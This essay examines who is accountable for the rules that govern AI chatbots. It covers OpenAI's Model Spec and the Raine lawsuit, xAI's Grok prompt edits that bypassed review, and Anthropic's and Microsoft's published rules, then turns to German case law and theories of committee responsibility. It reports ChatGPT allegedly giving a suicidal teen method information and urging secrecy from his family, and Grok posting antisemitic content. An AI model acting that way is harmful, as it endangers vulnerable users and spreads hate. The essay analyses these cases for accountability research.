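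Strictly speaking, these two instructions are compatible, although Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that they contradict each other. Crisis-line volunteers stay on the phone with people in despair without helping them to harm themselves. The instruction to continue the conversation also has a good reason behind it, since a chatbot that breaks off may leave a distressed person more alone. But it is much easier for a model to refuse outright than to hold a long, sympathetic conversation without ever giving way, and the approvers could have foreseen that.

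It is less certain that the new text changed the chatbot. The lawyers write that the Model Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. But the first version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), was a draft that the company said it had "not yet used" in its current form, though parts of it drew on documents already used in training. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, likewise described how the company intended to use it. These statements weaken the claim that publication on 8 May made GPT-4o less safe on 13 May. They also raise the possibility that OpenAI had made the change earlier, in internal guidance that other people approved.

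The announcement also casts some doubt on a smaller allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI*, that the Model Spec told ChatGPT to assume users meant well and forbade it to ask what they intended. OpenAI's list of desired behaviours included assuming "best intentions", but also asking clarifying questions when necessary. If the full rules restricted questions about a user's motives, they must still have allowed some clarifying questions.

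The lawyers next criticise the version of 12 February 2025. They allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content" and moved them to a section that only urged care in risky situations. According to Ostrovsky, OpenAI instead introduced a list of disallowed content and left self-harm off it. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm remained elsewhere in the document, and the list restricted "informational hazards". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, had treated information that enables self-harm as part of the rule on such hazards, so the 2025 restriction may have covered it too. But a trainer who checked only the February list would not have found self-harm named there.

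One wording change in February 2025 supports the family's case better than the list does. Under the May 2024 version, the assistant "should not" change or quit a conversation about mental health, and under the February version it "should never" do so. The lawyers use "never" in their summary of the May version, but in the passages they quote, the word appears only in the February version. They also report that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits their argument but does not establish what caused the increase. Since OpenAI's training can lag behind the Spec, the February wording may not have affected the model Adam was using.

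The rules were more to blame for some of ChatGPT's alleged answers than for others. According to the complaint, it gave Adam information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans. Giving information that enabled self-harm would have broken the rules in both the May and February versions, but continuing the conversation night after night would have complied with them. The lawyers argue that the harmful answers also followed from the rules, because ChatGPT kept acknowledging Adam's feelings, reassuring him and prolonging the exchange, as the February version called for. But that version also prohibited normalising harmful behaviour, and some of the replies the lawyers quote are hard to reconcile with that rule.

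The people who approved the rules would therefore have to defend the instruction to keep talking, and those who released GPT-4o would have to explain why it did not keep to the limits. On the release, the lawyers cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. The tests may have differed in other ways. On the day the family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

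These two problems made each other worse. In its rules, OpenAI told the assistant to stay in the kind of conversation where its safeguards were weakest. A policy specialist might reasonably approve that instruction if nobody had told her about the weakness, and an engineer who knew about the weakness might not have seen why it mattered for a rule about being supportive. Cross-functional approval is supposed to bring such facts together. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about both the instruction and the weakness when the company approved the February text.

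OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that, in its November 2025 court answer, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, from Particle.news, reports that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued that Adam had misused the service and that others shared the fault. They pointed to terms of use that require parental consent for minors and prohibit questions about self-harm. They also invoked Section 230, the US law that protects online services from many claims over content supplied by others.

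OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's first complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court full transcripts under seal. The figure of 100 referrals does not settle the dispute over the rules, since the Model Spec asked the assistant both to offer help and to keep talking. The family's lawyers accept that ChatGPT might mention help, but they object that it then continued the conversation.

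### Sam Altman and ten unnamed employees

The Raines sued three OpenAI companies, Altman, "John Doe Employees 1-10" and ten investors who are also unnamed. John Doe is a placeholder for a defendant whose name the plaintiff does not know. The lawyers promise to add the real names when they learn them.

The plaintiffs name Altman because of what they allege he did, not merely because he runs the company. They allege that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and that he knowingly brought forward the launch of GPT-4o while bypassing safety checks. If they can prove this, he would be individually accountable for those acts. A chief executive who had simply accepted his staff's advice would be in a different position, though he might still have to explain that decision.

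The unnamed employees are harder to identify. *Raine v. OpenAI* describes them as current or former executives, officers, managers and engineers who "participated in, directed, and/or authorized" decisions to cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o. They allegedly overrode recommendations to delay the launch, or prioritized features that held users' attention over suicide prevention. This description could cover both a senior executive who set the launch date and an engineer who followed it. The lawyers evidently don't know who made the decisions they want to challenge.

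Most of that description fits people who approved the model's release. The lawyers say that OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit parent company, published the Model Spec. So they do not clearly set out to sue the individuals who approved the wording of the self-harm rules, although they examine that wording at length. Someone who approved it might still be among the ten if the court counts a change to the rules as giving suicide prevention a lower priority.

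In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT. OpenAI and Altman supported this, but Adam's father opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a judge took charge of them, and it barred motions to force the other side to hand over evidence during the pause. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

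*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October the organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which they expected to join the coordinated cases, and that eight state attorneys general sued separately. The Raine case had apparently not come to trial by late 2026, and nobody seems to have publicly identified any of the ten employees.

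Other plaintiffs have not identified any more individuals. *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), filed about nine months after the Raines' amended complaint and by different lawyers, again lists ten John Doe employees. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) names only OpenAI companies and Altman, as does the state of Florida in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026). Altman remains the only individual identified, perhaps mainly because his position is public. The others may yet be identified through discovery, which is how New Mexico obtained Meta's internal messages. The plaintiffs who asked for the cases to be joined told the court to expect testimony from numerous corporate witnesses.

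### What the published versions reveal

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "transparency and accountability tool" and argues that publishing it helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". In these two cases, readers could tell from the text that sycophancy in the April 2025 update was a bug, because the rules discouraged it, and that ChatGPT's persistence in conversations about suicide was at least partly a feature. Without the published text, OpenAI could have called either one a mistake, and outsiders would have had little to check that claim against.

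OpenAI keeps dated versions of its Model Spec online, including those of 12 February 2025 and 11 April 2025. It also publishes the source text on GitHub, a website where people share files and track changes to them. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that OpenAI would stop writing a blog post for every update. Someone who wants to know whether a rule changed between two dates may therefore have to compare the versions line by line, but they can find out. They can also catch either side in a lawsuit misquoting the Model Spec.

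Published rules can also serve as evidence in court. The Raines' amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could increase the damages, and its account of how the rules changed is central to that charge. By contrast, outsiders learned of Meta's unpublished standards only through a leak. A developer might conclude that vague or private rules are safer, but OpenAI has not adopted either approach. *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* (Gülen, 2025) reported that OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025, while facing several lawsuits, to protect users aged 13 to 17.

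The date of a Model Spec version shows when OpenAI published a rule, but staff may have used the same wording in training months earlier, or engineers may not have applied it until later. Outsiders also cannot compare the Spec with all the detailed guidance and scoring behind it, where a change could matter just as much.

The published versions also don't show who proposed the word "never", whether any employee objected to it, which departments approved it, or what those departments knew about long conversations at the time. GitHub can show which account posted a new version, but that person may only have uploaded it. Because staff can comment on drafts, OpenAI may well have records of some of this, which the plaintiffs could request.

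## xAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

Three other developers have disclosed different parts of their process than OpenAI has. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published the instructions it gives its chatbot and publicly explained two failures. Anthropic names the people who wrote its rules. Microsoft released a draft of its rules in September 2026 and invited comments before using it in training.

### Grok and the bypassed review

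xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users of X, the social network that Musk also owns. Its replies depend partly on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question. A developer usually has to train a model before a change to its written rules has much effect, but a new line in a system prompt works almost at once. Anyone who can edit the prompt therefore holds power that drafters, raters and engineers would otherwise share.

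At about 3.15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, somebody edited Grok's prompt. Grok then repeatedly brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users asked about something else. xAI said the next day that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and "core values", and that it had bypassed the usual review of prompt changes. The statement appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

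xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review.

xAI did not name anyone. It said that a modification "was made" and that the review process "was circumvented". The news report *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* took this to mean that a single employee was at fault, and noted that xAI had not disclosed who the person was or how the model had been changed. Grok's answers described a prompt that told it to accept the "white genocide" story as real, but chatbots often invent such details. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* added that xAI had not said what happened to the staff involved.

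If one employee did act alone and against clear rules, that person would deserve most of the blame for Grok's answers, having caused them knowingly and, as far as anyone can tell, freely. But someone else had set up a review that an employee could skip in the middle of the night, and would still have to explain why it could be skipped.

"Circumvented" could also describe different failures. The employee may have had a password that allowed edits without a colleague's consent, in which case whoever granted that access should explain why. If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, the two of them share the blame. Or the employee may have used a route meant for urgent repairs. A company can reasonably keep such a route open at night if somebody checks each use in the morning.

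The people in charge of the review also had an earlier warning. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. From then on, its managers knew or should have known that staff could alter Grok's public answers without permission, so ignorance was a much weaker excuse in May than in February.

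Blaming one employee therefore addresses only who edited the prompt. xAI may have good reason to keep the employee's name private, since a junior engineer could face threats from strangers. It has less obvious reason to withhold the name of the manager in charge of the review, because answering for the review would be part of that manager's job.

### The July explanation

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI first responded that it was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted it, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove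 Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

Late that Friday, xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation. According to the statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, a code update on the night of 7 July had unexpectedly brought in "deprecated" instructions, which the company no longer intended to use. One of them, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. xAI said the update had made Grok susceptible to the views in users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not involved. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that xAI removed the old code and "refactored", or reorganised, the whole system.

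In May xAI implied that a person was at fault, but in July it blamed an update, an explanation close to the familiar excuse of a software bug. Somebody wrote the line about not being afraid to offend, and somebody presumably approved it before the company retired it. Other people may have released the July update without checking which instructions it would restore. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update, approving the rule and approving the release were separate decisions.

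The line from the holiday weekend may have mattered too. It appeared in xAI's published instructions and closely resembled the retired line. The company did not describe it as a rogue edit. Czopek thinks Grok's instructions and the material it drew on both probably played a part. If so, whoever approved the new line shares responsibility for the posts, even if the code update made them much worse.

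Outsiders could quote and date that line because xAI had published its prompts, as promised. But a published prompt shows the instructions a company means to give, so readers might never see old instructions that return by accident.

Musk had promoted an update a few days earlier that he said would "significantly" improve Grok's answers, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. After the incident he complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the fault on the users. It is unclear whether this was the update that brought back the old instructions, but an executive who publicly takes credit for a change is an obvious person to ask when it goes wrong. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, offered her resignation after the incident, but the timing alone does not show that she was taking responsibility for Grok.

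### Anthropic's named authors

Anthropic calls the rules for its Claude models a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is unusually specific about who wrote it. The title page of the version published on 21 January 2026 lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, and then "several Claude models, and many other contributors". The acknowledgements thank colleagues and outside reviewers, and Willison (2026) notes that they include a list of the outside reviewers.

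This gives the public particular people to question, and at least one of them had already answered. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got the model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Willison recounts that Askell, one of the people responsible for the text, quickly confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. When Meta's standards leaked, a company spokesman responded instead.

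Askell has since explained the constitution in interviews, including one with Lawfare, whose hosts introduced her as the constitution's primary author and the leader of Anthropic's personality alignment team. Carlsmith (2026) gave a talk at Yale Law School on writing such documents. He said he was speaking for himself, not his employer.

Employees often add that caveat, but it matters here because an author can explain why a passage reads as it does without having had the power to adopt it or the authority to defend it on the company's behalf. The interviewers and the Yale audience could ask questions but could not impose consequences, so by Bovens's definition Askell and Carlsmith were giving information voluntarily.

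The title page does not show who gave final approval. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was senior enough to have taken part in that decision, but his being listed as an author is no evidence that he did. The list also doesn't show who wrote which passage. If a paragraph on medical advice later proved harmful, Askell might have drafted it, argued against it or seen it only after someone else changed it. The "many other contributors" reintroduce the problem of many hands, though on a smaller scale than at a company that names nobody.

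The credit to Claude models has a limited effect on who is responsible. A model may have suggested a sentence, but people at Anthropic decided to keep it and would have to explain that decision.

Anthropic's document uses "we" to mean the company when it discusses possible errors. Anthropic expects that parts of its current thinking may come to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and it intends to revise the document as its understanding improves. OpenAI accepted corporate responsibility for its sycophantic update after the event. Before any particular harm occurred, Anthropic conceded that its rules might be wrong, which makes it harder for the company to blame the model for following them. The concession does not identify anyone inside the company as responsible.

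Anthropic also treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. If Anthropic faced a case like Meta's, where the company said its working guidance contradicted its policy, an employee who approved the guidance could not claim to have been following an equally valid rule.

Anthropic expects to keep revising the text, so the names on the January title page may not fit later versions. A future edition could carry Askell's name above a passage she had opposed. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to asking Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to saying so publicly whenever it overrides either of them. Neither would have a veto, but readers would know when the lead author had objected, and whoever overruled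 her would have to expect questions. Anthropic would still need to name that person so that outsiders knew whom to ask.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, released a 37-page draft called the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Its overriding aim is to keep people in meaningful control of AI. Woollacott (2026) explains in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that models must not help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. They must also accept correction and shutdown, and treat any breach of the code as a failure.

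Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, presented the draft in a Reuters interview, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft had worked on the draft for five to six months and consulted experts. It then gave the public six weeks to comment, until late October, and asked for views on unsettled questions such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. Woollacott reports that Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide its models from 2027.

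Asking for comments before training lets outsiders object while the company can still change a rule easily. It also makes it harder for the approvers to plead ignorance later. Suppose a psychiatrist writes in to say that a proposed rule would keep suicidal teenagers talking to a chatbot late into the night, and Microsoft adopts the rule anyway. The approvers could hardly say afterwards that nobody had foreseen the danger, though they could still say that the letter never reached them, perhaps because a junior employee had condensed a thousand comments into two pages. An inquiry would need to establish who read the comments, what the approvers received and why they rejected the advice.

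Microsoft does not seem to have said whether it will publish the comments or its reasons for rejecting them, or who will make the final choice. Suleyman is the obvious person to ask, since he spoke for the draft and runs the organisation that issued it. But that does not show that he will approve the final version, and other executives may have to agree to it. Members of the public who comment are advisers without a vote, so commenting does not make them responsible if Microsoft adopts a harmful rule that they failed to notice.

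In the draft, Microsoft also says its AI is not conscious and rejects legal personhood for models. On that view, only people and companies could be liable for a bad rule. Microsoft told the public it wanted to be transparent about its approach to creating safe AI, and naming the person who approves the final code would be an easy way to do so.

### What the three companies disclose

Microsoft and Anthropic have both committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Companies can use this voluntary code to comply with the AI Act. It is less clear whether a regulator could use it to demand the name of whoever approved a behaviour rule. Plaintiffs can seek internal records from any of the three companies.

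In the table, "not disclosed" means only that no public answer has been found. The companies may well have records of the names and objections.

| | xAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules published | Grok's system prompts, on GitHub since May 2025 | Constitution, January 2026 | Draft code, September 2026 |
| Authors named | Not disclosed | Five people, along with unnamed contributors and Claude models | Not disclosed |
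| Approver named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Objections recorded | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Outside body able to ask who approved a rule | Not disclosed | Committed to the EU code; power to ask this not disclosed | Committed to the EU code; power to ask this not disclosed |

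## The German leather spray case and the vote that changes nothing

Even if a developer published how each approver voted, an approver could still say that the rule would have passed without her. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had to answer that defence in its *Lederspray-Urteil* (leather spray judgment) of 1990, a criminal case about managing directors who had unanimously agreed not to recall a shoe-care product. German lawyers have argued about the court's reasoning ever since.

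### The decision not to recall the spray

From late autumn 1980, a company that made leather sprays received reports that customers had fallen ill after using them. They coughed, struggled to breathe and ran a fever, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. Some needed intensive care, though most soon recovered. The company removed one ingredient and went back to an earlier supplier for another, but the reports continued. In April 1981 it stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but resumed a few days later because its own chemists had found nothing.

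On 12 May the four managing directors held a special meeting about the illnesses. The head of the company's central laboratory told them that tests had given no sign that the sprays were toxic and that there was therefore no reason for a recall. He proposed more tests by an outside institute and better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall only if the new tests revealed a "genuine product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of two sales subsidiaries heard about the decision afterwards and adopted it for their own companies.

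More customers fell ill. The company began a recall in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened. Nobody ever identified the harmful substance.

A court in Mainz convicted two of the four directors and the heads of both subsidiaries. Of the other two directors, one had died and the court had separated the other's case. The court treated up to four early injuries as negligent and 38 injuries after the meeting as intentional, in the legal sense that the defendants knew of the danger and accepted it. Three of the convicted defendants received suspended prison sentences of 12 to 18 months and fines, and the fourth received only a fine. The BGH upheld these penalties but acquitted the head of the laboratory, whom the Mainz court had fined for informing and advising the directors badly.

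The directors were in a similar position to people who approve behaviour rules. An expert had reassured them, and each ran only one part of the business: chemistry, technology and purchasing, administration, or sales. The court held that they could not wait for chemists to find the cause when so many customers had fallen ill in the same way. It accepted that a director's duties are normally limited to his own department, but said that all the directors must act when a problem affects the whole company. This one involved every department, from the formula to the handling of complaints.

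A rule on how a chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers also concerns several departments. By the court's reasoning, a lawyer who approved the rule could hardly say she had approved only its legality. But the comparison is limited, because managing directors share a duty to run the whole company, which an employee on a rules committee usually doesn't have.

### How the court answered the defence

The spray company's directors decided by majority, so none of them could order a recall alone. The Mainz judges had overlooked this. The BGH corrected them, holding that each director had to do only what was possible and reasonable to get a joint decision to recall the sprays.

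This correction made the defence stronger. In German law, a failure to act causes a harm if the required act would have prevented it. Each of the four directors could say that even if they had argued and voted for a recall, the other three might have outvoted them, and the customers would still have fallen ill.

For the intentional injuries, the court treated the defendants as co-perpetrators, people who commit an offence together and whose contributions the law attributes to one another. The directors had a duty they could fulfil only together, and at the meeting they jointly decided not to. The subsidiary heads became co-perpetrators when they approved and adopted the decision, because the injuries in question had not yet happened.

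The negligent injuries came before the meeting, so the court could not rely on a joint decision. It reasoned that when a measure needs several people's cooperation, everyone who fails to contribute is a cause of the failure to act. A director cannot excuse himself by saying that the others would have outvoted him, unless he did everything possible and reasonable to persuade them. Otherwise each director could escape responsibility by pointing to his colleagues' equally wrongful inaction, which the court thought obviously could not be right.

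### What criminal lawyers objected to

Critics generally accepted that the directors had caused the injuries, but many disliked how the court showed it. Puppe (2004), in *Wider die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft*, objects that the judges declared the directors co-perpetrators without giving reasons, then added their votes together and found that the total had caused the harm. The objection is a little harsh, because the court did point to the unanimous decision. But the court did call the directors a group before showing what any one of them had caused.

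Satzger (2014), in *Kausalität und Gremienentscheidungen*, reports that some lawyers call this a "trick" for avoiding the question of causation. He thinks the reasoning can work for intentional offences, where the co-perpetrators' acts need only have caused the harm together. It does not work for negligence, because most German lawyers believe that people cannot jointly plan to be careless. He thinks the court argued from the result it wanted on negligence.

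Some scholars have proposed a new category of negligent co-perpetration to fill this gap. Puppe opposes it because of a Swiss case in which two young men each rolled a boulder down a slope without checking who was below. One boulder killed an angler, and nobody could establish whose it was. The Swiss Federal Court held both men responsible, although one of them had not caused the death. Puppe sees each person's carelessness as an individual failure, not a joint one.

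The same distinction matters for behaviour rules. If seven reviewers voted for a harmful rule, all seven helped to pass it. But if one of two drafters inserted a harmful sentence and no record shows which one, the other is not responsible for inserting it. Both may have to explain why they kept no record, which is a separate failing.

Puppe argues that a committee vote needs no new category, because one can show that each yes vote was a cause. Her test is close to the one Thompson borrows from Hart and Honoré. If all five members of a board vote yes and three votes are enough, each vote is a necessary part of some group of three that could have passed the decision. Christoph Knauer objected that this merely leaves out the surplus votes. Puppe answers that a causal explanation should leave out surplus facts, because including them makes every real cause look unnecessary.

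Satzger reaches a similar result by comparing votes with doses of poison. If two people each give a victim half a lethal dose, both doses are needed. If each gives a full lethal dose, either would have been enough. A 4–1 vote combines these cases, since no yes vote could pass the decision alone, but there is one more yes vote than necessary. Satzger rejects the easier argument that a decision passed by four votes is a different decision from one passed by three, because the customer inhales the same spray either way.

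### The argument from making no difference

The directors' defence is an instance of a general argument that any approver could use:

1. I am responsible for a harm only if my act made a difference to whether it happened.
2. The rule would have passed however I voted, so my vote made no difference.
3. Therefore I am not responsible for the harm.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the premises. The vote often made no difference, but a reviewer could also have questioned the draft, asked for test results or persuaded two colleagues. The BGH's duty to do everything possible and reasonable rests on this point. An approver who never spoke up cannot be sure that speaking up would have been useless.

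The premise that responsibility requires making a difference has some appeal. In *Responsibility, Order Ethics, and Group Agency*, Lütge and Mukerji defend the control principle, under which nobody should be held responsible for what is beyond their control. If a committee must be unanimous, each member controls whether it reaches a decision, but a member whose colleagues would have passed the rule anyway has no such control. Lütge and Mukerji accept that this member may still be a cause of the outcome, but they distinguish causing an outcome from controlling it.

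In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees offer a way to keep the idea of control and still hold the approvers responsible. For causation they use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which is close to Puppe's. They also require that the person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, which is easier than preventing it. A reviewer who joined a 5–0 vote could have voted no. The rule would still have passed, but her vote would not have been part of any set of votes sufficient to pass it.

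The dispute is therefore about whether a person must control the outcome to be responsible, or only her own part in it. Requiring control over the outcome leads to a strange result. If five people all gladly approved a dangerous rule, none of them would be responsible, because no single vote changed the result. If three people passed the same rule against two objectors, all three would be responsible. The control principle is more plausible when it applies to a person's own contribution, and that version does not excuse someone who voted to approve the rule.

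This reply depends on Braham and van Hees's assumption that people know the relevant facts and have reasonable alternatives, but real reviewers sometimes lack both. The NESS test also treats a member of a 5–0 majority like a member of a 3–2 majority, though many people would judge them differently.

### Degrees of responsibility for five departments

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that does distinguish them. A person who contributed to an outcome has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's act pivotal. Someone who was not a cause has a degree of 0.

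Suppose the legal, policy, engineering, safety and product departments each have one vote on the strict-diet rule. If any one department can block the rule, each approval is pivotal without any other vote changing, so k is 0 and each approver's degree of responsibility is 1.

Suppose the committee passes the rule 5–0 under majority rule. The lawyer's vote would become pivotal if two other departments switched, making the result 3–2, so her k is 2 and her degree of responsibility is 1/3. The same is true of the other four. If the actual vote is 3–2, each of the three approvers has degree 1 and the two objectors have degree 0.

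Suppose any of the five departments can refuse the rule, but all five approve it, and the chief executive would have overruled any refusal. A refusal by the safety department would then have stopped the rule only if the chief executive had also been unwilling to overrule it. Because that requires one other change, each department's degree of responsibility is 1/2, down from 1 without the chief executive.

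| Arrangement | Vote | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any department can refuse | 5–0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority rule | 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Majority rule | 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Majority rule | 3–2 | 0 | 1 |
| Any department can refuse, but the chief executive would overrule it | 5–0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Majority rule, but the chief executive would overrule a refusal | 5–0 | 3 | 1/4 |

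The figures for the chief executive depend on how we describe her. If her readiness to overrule counts as a standing decision, she also has degree 1/2 when any department can refuse, although she never had to act. If overruling counts as an act that she did not perform, Chockler and Halpern's definition lets us hold that fact fixed, and each department's approval is pivotal again, with degree 1. The second description seems better if the departments approved willingly and never thought about her, while the first is better if they approved because they knew she would insist.

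A refusal would clearly change who is responsible under either description. If the safety department refuses and the chief executive overrules it, the rule still takes effect, but her degree of responsibility is 1 and the department's is 0. Overruling the department also requires an act that somebody can record, which would leave better evidence than the hearsay about a "Mark decision" at Meta.

The degrees of responsibility add up to 5 when each department can refuse and to 5/3 after a 5–0 majority vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also do not measure blame, because they don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible before acting. If the lawyer thought her yes vote was equally likely to end in a 5–0 or a 3–2 result, her degree of blame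 would be the average of 1/3 and 1, or 2/3, even if she later learned that everyone had agreed with her.

Even so, under this measure each member's responsibility for a unanimous decision shrinks as the committee grows. If 101 people voted under majority rule and all approved the diet rule, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/51. An executive could dilute everyone's responsibility by inviting more people to vote, even if none of them read the draft. The formula is a good measure of how far a vote was from being decisive, but a poor guide to how much criticism the voter deserves.

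### Complicity through a joint intention

The philosopher Christopher Kutz more directly rejects the premise about making a difference. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong or harm are accountable for what the others involved do, whatever difference their own part makes. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the fire, but each airman intended to do his part in the raid.

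On this view, an approver is accountable because she joined her colleagues in permitting something. She remains accountable even if the proposal had more votes than it needed, or if a chief executive was ready to overrule a refusal. This explains why it seems wrong for a willing approver to use a large majority as an excuse. The view resembles the BGH's reasoning about co-perpetrators, except that Kutz is concerned with moral accountability, not punishment.

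It is hard to say what the approvers intended to do together. Puppe raises this objection against lawyers who base joint liability on a shared project. Doctors in a hospital might share the project of anaesthetising a patient, operating on him, curing him or running the hospital, and each description includes a different group of people. Similarly, the departments at Meta might have shared the project of issuing a 200-page document or of permitting romantic talk with children, but only someone who knew of the passage on romantic talk could have intended to permit it.

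Kutz's account is therefore most convincing for a small group that discussed a particular rule and chose it. It is weaker for a long document that each department read in part. If silence counts as approval, a person who never opened the draft may not have intended to join in anything. She may still have been negligent, but her negligence does not depend on what her colleagues intended.

### Responsibility voids

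Sometimes nobody is responsible for an outcome even if every participant is judged fairly. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void. In their simplest example, two friends have agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each is responsible for choosing a place, but neither could have improved the chance of meeting by choosing the other one.

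A committee can approve a rule that all its members think should be rejected. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to procedures that allow this, in which members vote on several questions separately and the majority answers determine the decision. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a draft rule is lawful, whether it is safe and whether the model can follow it. The first objects only that it is unlawful, the second only that it is unsafe, and the third only that the model cannot follow it. Each question receives two yes votes out of three, so the rule passes.

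Pettit concludes that none of the reviewers is responsible for the decision. Each reviewer's two yes votes did help to pass the rule, but a reviewer could have avoided this only by answering a question dishonestly, which a company should not want. It seems fairer to question whoever designed a procedure with no final vote on the rule as a whole. Thompson's idea of design responsibility fits this case well.

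Braham and van Hees prove that, in a large class of procedures without a dictator (one person who can force any outcome), a procedure can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to be fragmented, so that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee's vote is a three-way tie among Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie, and only the chair is responsible for both features.

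A company that wants several departments to share the decision must therefore accept some fragmentation of responsibility or risk a void, where nobody is responsible. Fragmentation is tolerable if it is clear which department is responsible for which part. An outsider could then ask the safety department why a diet rule had no age limit and the lawyers why they thought it was legal. It would be harder to find someone who could defend the whole rule, as a named decision-maker could.

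In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for a responsible individual even in a responsibility void. They start from a strict definition: a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever the others did. For example, two factories on a river might each have enough pollutant to kill all the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its waste, and factory B then decides, knowing A's choice. If A dumps its waste, B can no longer save the fish. But A could not have guaranteed their survival either, since B might have killed them, so nobody is responsible under the strict definition.

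A could, however, have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible. If it had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived, and B would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. With more participants, there can be third and higher orders. They prove that if n participants each act once, in turn and knowing the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower.

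Suppose the five departments vote in turn under majority rule, and all approve. No department could have guaranteed the rule's rejection. But if one of the first three had refused, the fourth could have refused too and left the deciding vote to the fifth. This idea therefore makes the first three departments third-order responsible for the rule. The fourth and fifth are not responsible at any order, because the rule already had its majority when they voted.

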